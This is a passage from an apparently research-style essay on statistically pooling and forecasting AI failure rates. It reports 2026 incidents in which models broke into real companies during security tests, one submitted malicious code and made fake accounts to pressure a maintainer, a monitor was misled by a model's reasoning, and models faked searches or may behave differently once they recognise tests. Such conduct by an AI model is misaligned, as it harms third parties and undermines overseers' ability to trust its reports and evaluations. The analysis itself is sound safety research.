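With four developers, the two hyperpriors give results that differ by a factor of seven. An analyst who ignored the families would see a difference of only 20% and wrongly conclude that the choice of hyperprior hardly matters.

Turkel and colleagues ran into this limit when they checked whether newer AI models had improved more on tasks with secret solutions or on tasks with public ones. They averaged the changes within each family and treated the four families as independent units. The mean difference was −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0. With only four units, a 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors on each side of the mean, instead of the usual 2.

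Variation among one developer's models can also depend on the kind of failure. Anthropic rebuilt one of its security incidents as a simulation and ran several of its models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These odds differ about ninefold, whereas the odds of passing a task in OpenGameEval differed by a factor of only 1.3 among the three Claude models. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation applies to real events, and describes Mythos 5 as an outlier. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to use a value of ω from ability tests when estimating rates of harmful behaviour.

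### Break-ins during security tests as failure counts

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. These cases look like the failure records a hierarchical model needs. Each developer would be a unit, with counts of break-ins and test runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The testing firm Irregular had provided the environments. On 5 August Meta disclosed a breach by one of its AI models and blamed a misconfiguration by the same firm, in a statement reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached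 a third-party company during testing*. Google followed in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular.

The publicly known number of cases from Irregular's tests changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 3 | 0 | 0 |
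| 10 August | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 September | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An analyst comparing the developers on 1 August would have recorded zero cases for Google, although its three cases were already more than two months old. Zeros like this mean that a developer has disclosed nothing, and a statistical model that treats them as failure-free records will underestimate failure rates.

Counts also depend on how hard each developer looks for incidents. Anthropic found the intrusions only because it searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed a separate break-out. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed them, and the first search missed a fourth incident, from January. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six more cases as it introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems. A developer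 that improves its reporting may therefore appear to become less safe.

#### What counts as one failure

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. One of the other runs uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An analyst could count three incidents, six runs or more than 15 affected systems.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests an even lower count. It describes the developers' disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" and traces them to a single issue in one test scenario, where the target company's made-up name happened to match a real website. Anthropic, however, reported a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. ComplexDiscovery also argues that the wider set of cases that summer was not one escape repeated, since OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated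 environment through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

Public databases do not settle whether AI models or developers are exchangeable, because a count of entries would depend as much on how editors group cases as on how the models behave. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) groups cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in one entry, while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's cases in a separate entry.

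Anthropic even changed how it classified the failures. In July, it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which an AI model does not act as its developers intend. In September, after a closer analysis, it attributed them partly to misalignment, saying that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. An analyst counting alignment failures would have recorded none in July and several in September for the same events.

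#### What counts as exposure

Different choices of exposure give very different rates, even for Anthropic alone.

| Count | Exposure | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs in the first search | 21 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs in the first search | 43 |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 0.015 |

The highest rate is almost 3,000 times the lowest. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which the connection was open and a real system was within reach, and neither denominator measures it. The wider search included many records unrelated to security tests, and the narrower one covered runs in which an AI model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it came across a real target.

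An incident rate of this kind is a product of two probabilities:

P(break-in) = P(test exposes a real target) × P(AI model attacks it | exposed)

Only the last factor, how often the AI model attacks once a real target is exposed, is a property of the model. Suppose one developer's tests expose a real target in 1% of runs, and its AI model attacks in 1% of those. Another developer's tests expose a real target in 0.1% of runs, and its AI model attacks in 10% of those. Both have one break-in per 10,000 runs, although the second AI model is ten times as likely to attack when it has the opportunity. Pooling the overall rates would treat the two AI models as equally dangerous.

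#### A more comparable set of runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced better data by accident when it ran one security challenge 122 times and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. It applied one definition throughout and recorded 19 actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI tested seven AI models.

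The pooled rate is 10 in 122, or 8% of runs. If the seven AI models had about 17 runs each, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in roughly half of its runs and five AI models never did. The 8% rate would then describe nearly all of them poorly. The 17 actions are also not independent failures, because several occurred within the same run. AI Incident Database editors gave the episode a single incident number.

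The two AI models' counts were not independent either. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One model's failure thus gave another an opportunity to fail, and no population distribution of failure rates can represent this dependence.

### Causes that many copies share

The misconfigured tests affected several developers because they hired the same testing firm. Nuclear analysts call this a common-cause failure. It makes the developers' failure counts correlated even when the failure rates are known, as a grid disturbance does when it affects two plants.

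Common causes of failure are a greater concern for a deployed AI model than for a fleet of pumps. Two pumps of the same design still differ in wear and installation, but copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that triggers a flaw in one copy will often trigger it in the rest. A million conversations with one model therefore count as repeated trials of a single unit, and they provide no information about how failure rates vary between units.

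Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI model run for 100 days without a failure. If the copies fail independently, this is a record of 100,000 copy-days, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.003% per copy per day. But an event that would make every copy fail on the same day, such as a faulty update, could have happened on only 100 days. The upper limit on its probability is therefore about 3% per day, regardless of how many copies run.

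Whether copies fail independently or together also changes the consequences, even when the expected number of failures is the same. Suppose each of 1,000 copies fails at a rate of one in 100,000 per day. If the copies are independent, one fails about every 100 days, and two rarely fail on the same day. If a common cause accounts for all the failures, every copy fails at once, about once every 270 years on average. The difference would matter greatly to a hospital or bank that relied on all the copies.

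Common causes can also defeat safeguards. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another, much as reactors have backup pumps. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The same misleading argument caused both the harmful action and the failure to detect it, so multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would have greatly understated the risk.

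If the analyst can identify a common cause, the simplest remedy is to count it once and model it separately. For Irregular's tests, the analyst would estimate one rate of faulty environments for the testing firm and a separate chance of attacking a real target for each AI model. Causes not yet identified remain a problem, because a record without failures provides little evidence about them.

### Conditioning on known differences

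A defender of pooling can accept all of this and reply that AI models don't need to be exchangeable outright. De Finetti proposed partial exchangeability, in which units are exchangeable only within groups that share known features, such as the running modes of the Farley pumps. An analyst could group AI models by developer, safeguards and surrounding software, give every model the same test, and pool only the differences that remain.

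This reply is convincing for ordinary failures on a common test. OpenGameEval meets most of its requirements because it gives all 13 AI models the same tasks, tools, time limit and number of attempts. Anthropic's simulated incident shows that testers can do the same for a harmful action, by placing each AI model in the same situation and counting how often it attacks. If other developers ran the same simulation, the counts would be comparable, unlike the public disclosures.

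Conditioning on several features, however, soon leaves too few units in each group. Splitting thirteen AI models by four developers and two sizes leaves fewer than two per group on average. A regression on these features would need fewer parameters, but it would require assuming, for example, that size has the same effect at every developer.

The analyst also has to know which features matter, and developers do not always publish them. Kim and colleagues found two AI models, one from Google and one from Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A statistical model with a level for developers would treat this pair as unrelated, although for most purposes they look like one unit.

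A developer releases its model versions in order. Anthropic found that its production models had generally become less prone to the biased reasoning involved in its incidents. If the analyst expects such a trend, swapping the labels of the oldest and newest versions would change the prediction, so the versions are not exchangeable unless the statistical model includes the trend.

Partial exchangeability therefore gives a reasonable basis for pooling versions within a developer, and a weaker one for pooling across developers, because there are so few of them. It does not justify pooling the break-in counts, because the analyst would most need to condition on true exposure and the effort spent searching, and these are the features that differ most and are hardest to establish.

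### Checks before pooling

- **Unit.** Decide whether the unit is an AI model, an AI model with its tools and safeguards, or a developer. Never enter copies of one AI model as separate units.
- **Failure.** Write one definition and rescore every record with it. If an AI model does the scoring, choose one from outside the families under test and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.
- **Exposure.** Count only the attempts in which the failure could have happened.
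- **Missing reports.** Find out how each developer searched for failures. Treat an unsearched record as missing data, not as zero.
- **Causes.** Trace each failure to its cause, and look for testers, software or data that several units share.
- **Labels.** Ask whether swapping the names of any two AI models would change the prediction. If it would, add the reason to the statistical model as a group or a covariate.
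- **Clustering.** Calculate the share of variance between developers, compare it with the share after shuffling the labels, and report the effective number of units beside the actual number.
- **Sensitivity.** Fit the model with at least two hyperpriors for the spread between developers. Then leave out each developer in turn and see how well the others predict its failure rates.

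## Predicting the failure rate of a new, more capable AI model

A developer's next AI model will probably be more capable than any it has released, so forecasting its failure rate requires extrapolating beyond the existing records. Nuclear analysts met a simpler version of this problem with newly licensed plants. Atwood and colleagues warn in their handbook that nine of the 66 plants in its 1984 scram data had just entered service, and that all nine were among the 19 with the highest rates. If age made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 400,000. An analyst who knows the plants' ages therefore can't treat the plants as exchangeable.

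### Adding a covariate

The remedy is to let the failure rate depend on what the analyst knows about each unit:

ln λᵢ = a + b zᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ normal(0, σ²)

Here zᵢ is the covariate for unit i, a is the intercept and b is the slope. The unit effect uᵢ is the part of the log failure rate that the covariate does not explain. For the scrams, zᵢ could be 1 for a newly licensed plant and 0 for an older one. The typical rate of a new plant would then be e^b times that of an older plant.

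Statisticians call the assumption behind this model conditional exchangeability. The analyst expects new plants to have more scrams than old ones, but doesn't know beforehand which plants will do better or worse than others of their age. Swapping any two plants' unit effects would therefore not change the analyst's beliefs, although swapping the rates of a new plant and an old one would.

Partial pooling then pulls each estimate towards the line. Callaway, a new plant, had a raw rate of 7.98 scrams per 1,000 critical hours, and its estimate fell to 4.93 when the population model didn't account for age. If new plants had their own population distribution, gamma(2, 0.5) with a mean of 4, Callaway's estimate would be 14/2.004, or 7.0.

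### How far the prediction spreads

For AI models, the covariate could be a capability score. Suppose n earlier AI models have known failure rates, and write yᵢ for their logarithms. The least-squares line predicts ȳ + b̂(z − z̄) for a new AI model with score z, where a bar marks an average over the earlier models and

b̂ = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)yᵢ / S, with S = Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

The prediction can miss because the new AI model has its own unit effect, with variance σ². The height of the line is also uncertain, with variance σ²/n. An error in the slope, with variance σ²/S, matters more the further z lies from the average score. These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

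V(z) = σ² [1 + 1/n + (z − z̄)²/S]

Without the last term, this is the formula for the limit on how much a clinical trial could learn from past controls. The last term accounts for the added uncertainty from extrapolating.

Take eight AI models with capability scores from 1 to 8, so that z̄ is 4.5 and S is 42. Their residual spread, the estimate of σ, is 0.7 in log units, which means that a typical AI model lies a factor of two above or below the line. For a new AI model with a score of 9,

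V = 0.49 × (1 + 0.125 + 20.25/42) = 0.79

and the standard deviation is 0.89. Eight points and two fitted parameters leave six degrees of freedom, for which a 90% interval extends 1.94 standard deviations each way. That is 1.72 in log units, or a factor of 5.6.

The next table shows the same calculation for other scores, first with the straight line and then with a squared term added and the residual spread unchanged. Each entry is the factor by which the 90% interval extends above and below the prediction.

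| Score of the new AI model | Straight line | Curve with a squared term |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (centre of the data) | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 390 |

Allowing for a curve makes little difference within the range of the data, but it makes a forecast four points beyond that range useless. The factor of 8.5 is therefore valid only if the relation is straight, and data from eight AI models can't establish that.

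To turn these factors into rates, suppose the line is at one harmful action per 1,000 attempts at the average score and falls by 0.3 log units per point. At a score of 9, the predicted rate is 0.26 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.5. At a score of 12, it is 0.11 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.9. Even if the downward trend is real and linear, the new AI model could therefore fail almost as often as the old ones did on average.

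Data from more AI models would narrow the intervals, but even if the line were known exactly, the unit effect alone would leave a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The width also depends on the hyperprior. The intervals above use a hyperprior proportional to 1/σ, and one uniform in σ would widen the factor from 5.6 to 7.1 at a score of 9 and from 8.5 to 11 at a score of 12.

The example also assumes that the earlier failure rates are known exactly. If an AI model has x recorded failures, the sampling variance of its log rate is about 1/x. If each model had two failures, chance would add a variance of 0.5, as much as the real differences between the models. The log rate is undefined for a model with no failures, so the analyst should fit the counts directly instead of fitting a line to the logs of the raw rates.

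### Candidate covariates

Several properties of an AI model could serve as z, and each has a drawback.

| Covariate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Combines many benchmarks | The score of a future AI model is itself a forecast |
| Time horizon | Has a meaning outside the test | Equal steps in log time are not equal gains in ability |
| Training compute | The developer knows it in advance | Outsiders often don't, and it leaves out safety training |
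| Release date | Available for every AI model | Stands in for everything else that changed |
| Safeguards | Act directly on failures | No common scale across developers |

Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, a relation that is actually linear could look curved when the covariate is the logarithm of the time horizon. The abilities estimated by the item-response model avoid this problem, but their units are less familiar.

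Measuring capability alone may also not be enough. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring propensities as well, such as an AI model's tendency to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. It tests whether adding four propensities to 18 measures of capability improves predictions of which answers will be correct.

The slope can also differ between situations. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the situation across 11 test environments and fitted Bayesian regressions to the unsanctioned behaviour of 23 AI models. They did not find that strategic features became more or less influential as capability improved, but they found some evidence that models became more sensitive to conflicts between goals. A single slope for all harmful behaviour would average over these differences.

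Adding several covariates at once creates a collinearity problem. More capable AI models tend to be newer, to have used more compute and to have more safeguards, so the data contain little information about each property's separate effect. Suppose the analyst in the eight-model example adds a safeguards score that has the same spread as the capability score and a correlation of 0.95 with it. The standard error of each slope then grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or 3.2.

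This does little harm if the new AI model follows the old pattern. If the model scores 9 on both scales, its interval extends by a factor of 6.0, compared with 5.6 for capability alone. But if it scores 9 for capability and only 6 for safeguards, the factor is 14. The records contain no model similar to this second case, a capable AI model with lagging safeguards, which is the one that most needs a forecast.

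### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller sample

Researchers have had some success forecasting failures of the same AI model over a larger exposure, which is an easier problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability p that each test query produces a harmful output, even when none had yet appeared. They then studied how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

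The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a p of 4.6% and the worst in 100,000 has a p of 13%.

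When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The shape of the tail mattered, as it did for plants. In forecasts of the worst query, a lognormal alternative was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a record of zero failures. However, the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they extrapolate to more queries of the same AI model, not to a new one.

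### Forecasts for AI models before release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of new AI models' failure rates against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counted the failures. The study covered 20 categories of failure and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

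Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This correlation overstates the accuracy of the forecasts, because some categories are consistently far more common than others. In the nine categories of disallowed content, GPT-5.2's rates alone have a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-5.4's.

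A fairer baseline is to assume that the new AI model will have the same failure rates as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed, correctly predicting the direction in 12 of 13 cases where the rate for a disallowed-content category changed by at least half.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which an AI model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering might fix.

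The simulation method can only be used once the new AI model exists. It is like estimating a new unit's failure rate from its own operating data instead of predicting it from other units. The study's comparison method is closer to a regression on earlier units. For each category, it fitted a straight line between the log failure rate on deliberately difficult prompts and the log failure rate in real use, then used that line to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use from its rate on the difficult prompts. The simulation did better than this method in six of nine categories.

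That regression used only three earlier AI models, which leaves one degree of freedom. With a residual spread of 0.7, the 90% interval would run from about 1/160 of the predicted failure rate to about 160 times it, even at the centre of the data.

### A trend that failed and then worked

We can also test the simplest forecast against the published rates. It extends a straight line through the log rates of earlier releases, counting each release as one step. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

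| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Line's forecast for GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Line's forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 127 | 39.0 | 31 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 155 | 63.4 | 88 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 40 | 110.2 | 88 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 11 | 15.9 | 18 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 18 | 11.4 | 9.1 |

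For GPT-5.2, the line predicted less accurately than assuming no change in seven of the nine categories of disallowed content. It was off by a factor of seven for hate and about forty for extremism, which was very rare. For the next release, the line was fitted to three points instead of two. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.4 in all nine categories and more accurate than the no-change assumption in six.

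An analyst who saw only the second result would have thought the method excellent. The nine categories share one AI model, one grader and the same users, so they are not nine independent tests. Each forecast has only one held-out unit.

The rates also changed for reasons unrelated to the AI model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation within a single release was larger than the typical change from one release to the next, though they caution that changes to instructions and other adjustments during each release complicate this comparison. A regression that gives each AI model one fixed failure rate treats all the variation within a release as noise.

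### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The best recent comparison of severe harmful actions across several AI models comes from the security challenge in which AISI's test agents acted on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

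In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated scenarios of this kind and ran eight AI models through them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| AI model | Runs | Tried to deliver | Main reason for not doing so |
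|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

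The failure rate rises with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. It then falls almost to zero in the Claude models released after Mythos 5. A line through the log-odds of the first two Claude models would have predicted a 96% failure rate for the next one, but its actual rate was 1%.

The fall may have happened because Anthropic's later training worked or because the newer AI models recognised the test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so far more often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

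To quantify the second reading, suppose an AI model never attacks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share q of runs, and otherwise attacks at a rate r. Testers then observe an attack rate of (1 − q)r. If Mythos 5.1 had the same r as Mythos 5, 60%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to produce the observed rate of 0.3%. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, r would be 3%, which is ten times the observed rate but a twentieth of Mythos 5's.

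A share of 99.5% is high but not absurd. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests when asked directly. In separate sabotage tests, UK AISI found that every AI model it tried could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when prompted. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted or act on it, and its written reasoning may not show whether it did.

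Other results show that an AI model with a rate near zero in one set of scenarios can have a high rate in a closely related one. In Anthropic's simulation of a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. When the institute restarted AI models from a summary of the original incident, with the attack already under way, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and even GPT-5.5 frequently continued it. Improved training probably explains part of the fall in rates, but how much is unknown.

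Bias can also make a failure rate too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have attacked because it believed nobody would be harmed. Its 32% could therefore be higher than its rate on real systems, while the newer Claude models' figures could be too low.

An AI model's statements about an action can't safely replace tests of its behavior. In the restarted incident, six of seven AI models often continued the attack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, they said it would harm real people. These findings warrant some caution because Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, including its own.

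### Whether the slope holds beyond the data

The case for extrapolating is that large changes in ability usually build up from many small ones. The OpenAI rates typically changed by a factor of about 1.5 from one release to the next. If the next AI model is built in much the same way, an analyst has some reason to expect its rate to be near the line.

Some apparent thresholds also come from how performance is measured. Suppose an AI model must succeed at all ten steps of an attack.

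| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The log-odds of success at a step rise smoothly, by about 1.5 per row. But a tester who counts only completed attacks in 500 attempts would probably see none at first and then more than 50. Counting the intermediate steps would have given warning of the rise. The institute recorded five stages, from investigating an outsider to delivering the code, and all eight AI models frequently reached the first.

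This defence of smoothness doesn't justify the original regression, because a straight line in the log failure rate would go from 0.1% to 11% and then to more than 100%. The log-odds are a better scale for common failures, but an analyst who has seen no failures cannot know where on the curve the AI models lie.

The reasons for the zeros also matter, and a regression on counts doesn't account for them. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because of practical barriers, which a more capable AI model may overcome, and its successors had rates of 7% and 32%. Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, so there is less reason to expect greater capability to raise its successors' rates, provided that judgement doesn't depend on recognising the test.

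New abilities are harder to account for because they can cause kinds of failure that earlier AI models never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no regression on earlier models could have predicted its rate. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning changes in what an AI model can do, such as which tools it can use.

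Developers also change training in response to failures. If they train against a dangerous trend, the slope describes their earlier training. This can make a forecast too pessimistic, as it would have been for the Claude models after Mythos 5. If the new training mainly teaches AI models to behave well in tests they can recognise, it makes the forecast too optimistic.

The objections seem stronger than the defence for rare and severe failures, but weaker for common ones over a single step. A rising trend in the failure rate is a good reason to test more, but a falling trend should not be a reason to test less. If a rising trend turns out to be wrong, the developer has done some unnecessary testing, whereas if a falling trend is wrong, people may rely on an AI model that nobody has tested enough.

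### From forecast to test

Once the new AI model exists, the forecast can serve as the prior for analysing its test results. In the eight-model example, a gamma(1.26, 3,120) distribution has about the same centre and spread on the log scale as the forecast for a score of 9. The eight earlier models therefore provide about as much information about the new model's failure rate as 1.3 failures in 3,100 attempts would.

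An analyst who doubts that the line holds for the new model can use the robust prior from clinical trials. In the table, this prior is a mixture of the forecast, with a weight of 0.8, and a much vaguer gamma(0.5, 50) distribution, with a weight of 0.2. Rates are per 1,000 attempts.

| Failures in 1,000 attempts | Raw rate | Estimate with the forecast alone | Estimate with the robust prior | Final weight on the vague part |
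|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.97 |

Three failures would cast serious doubt on the line, and six would nearly rule it out. A test with no failures is much weaker evidence for the line, because the estimate of about 0.3 per 1,000 would still rest mainly on the earlier AI models, which supply three-quarters of the attempts used to calculate it. The developer would need about 10,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence, from the new AI model's record alone, that its failure rate is below 0.3 per 1,000. The AI model would also have to behave in those tests as it does in real use.
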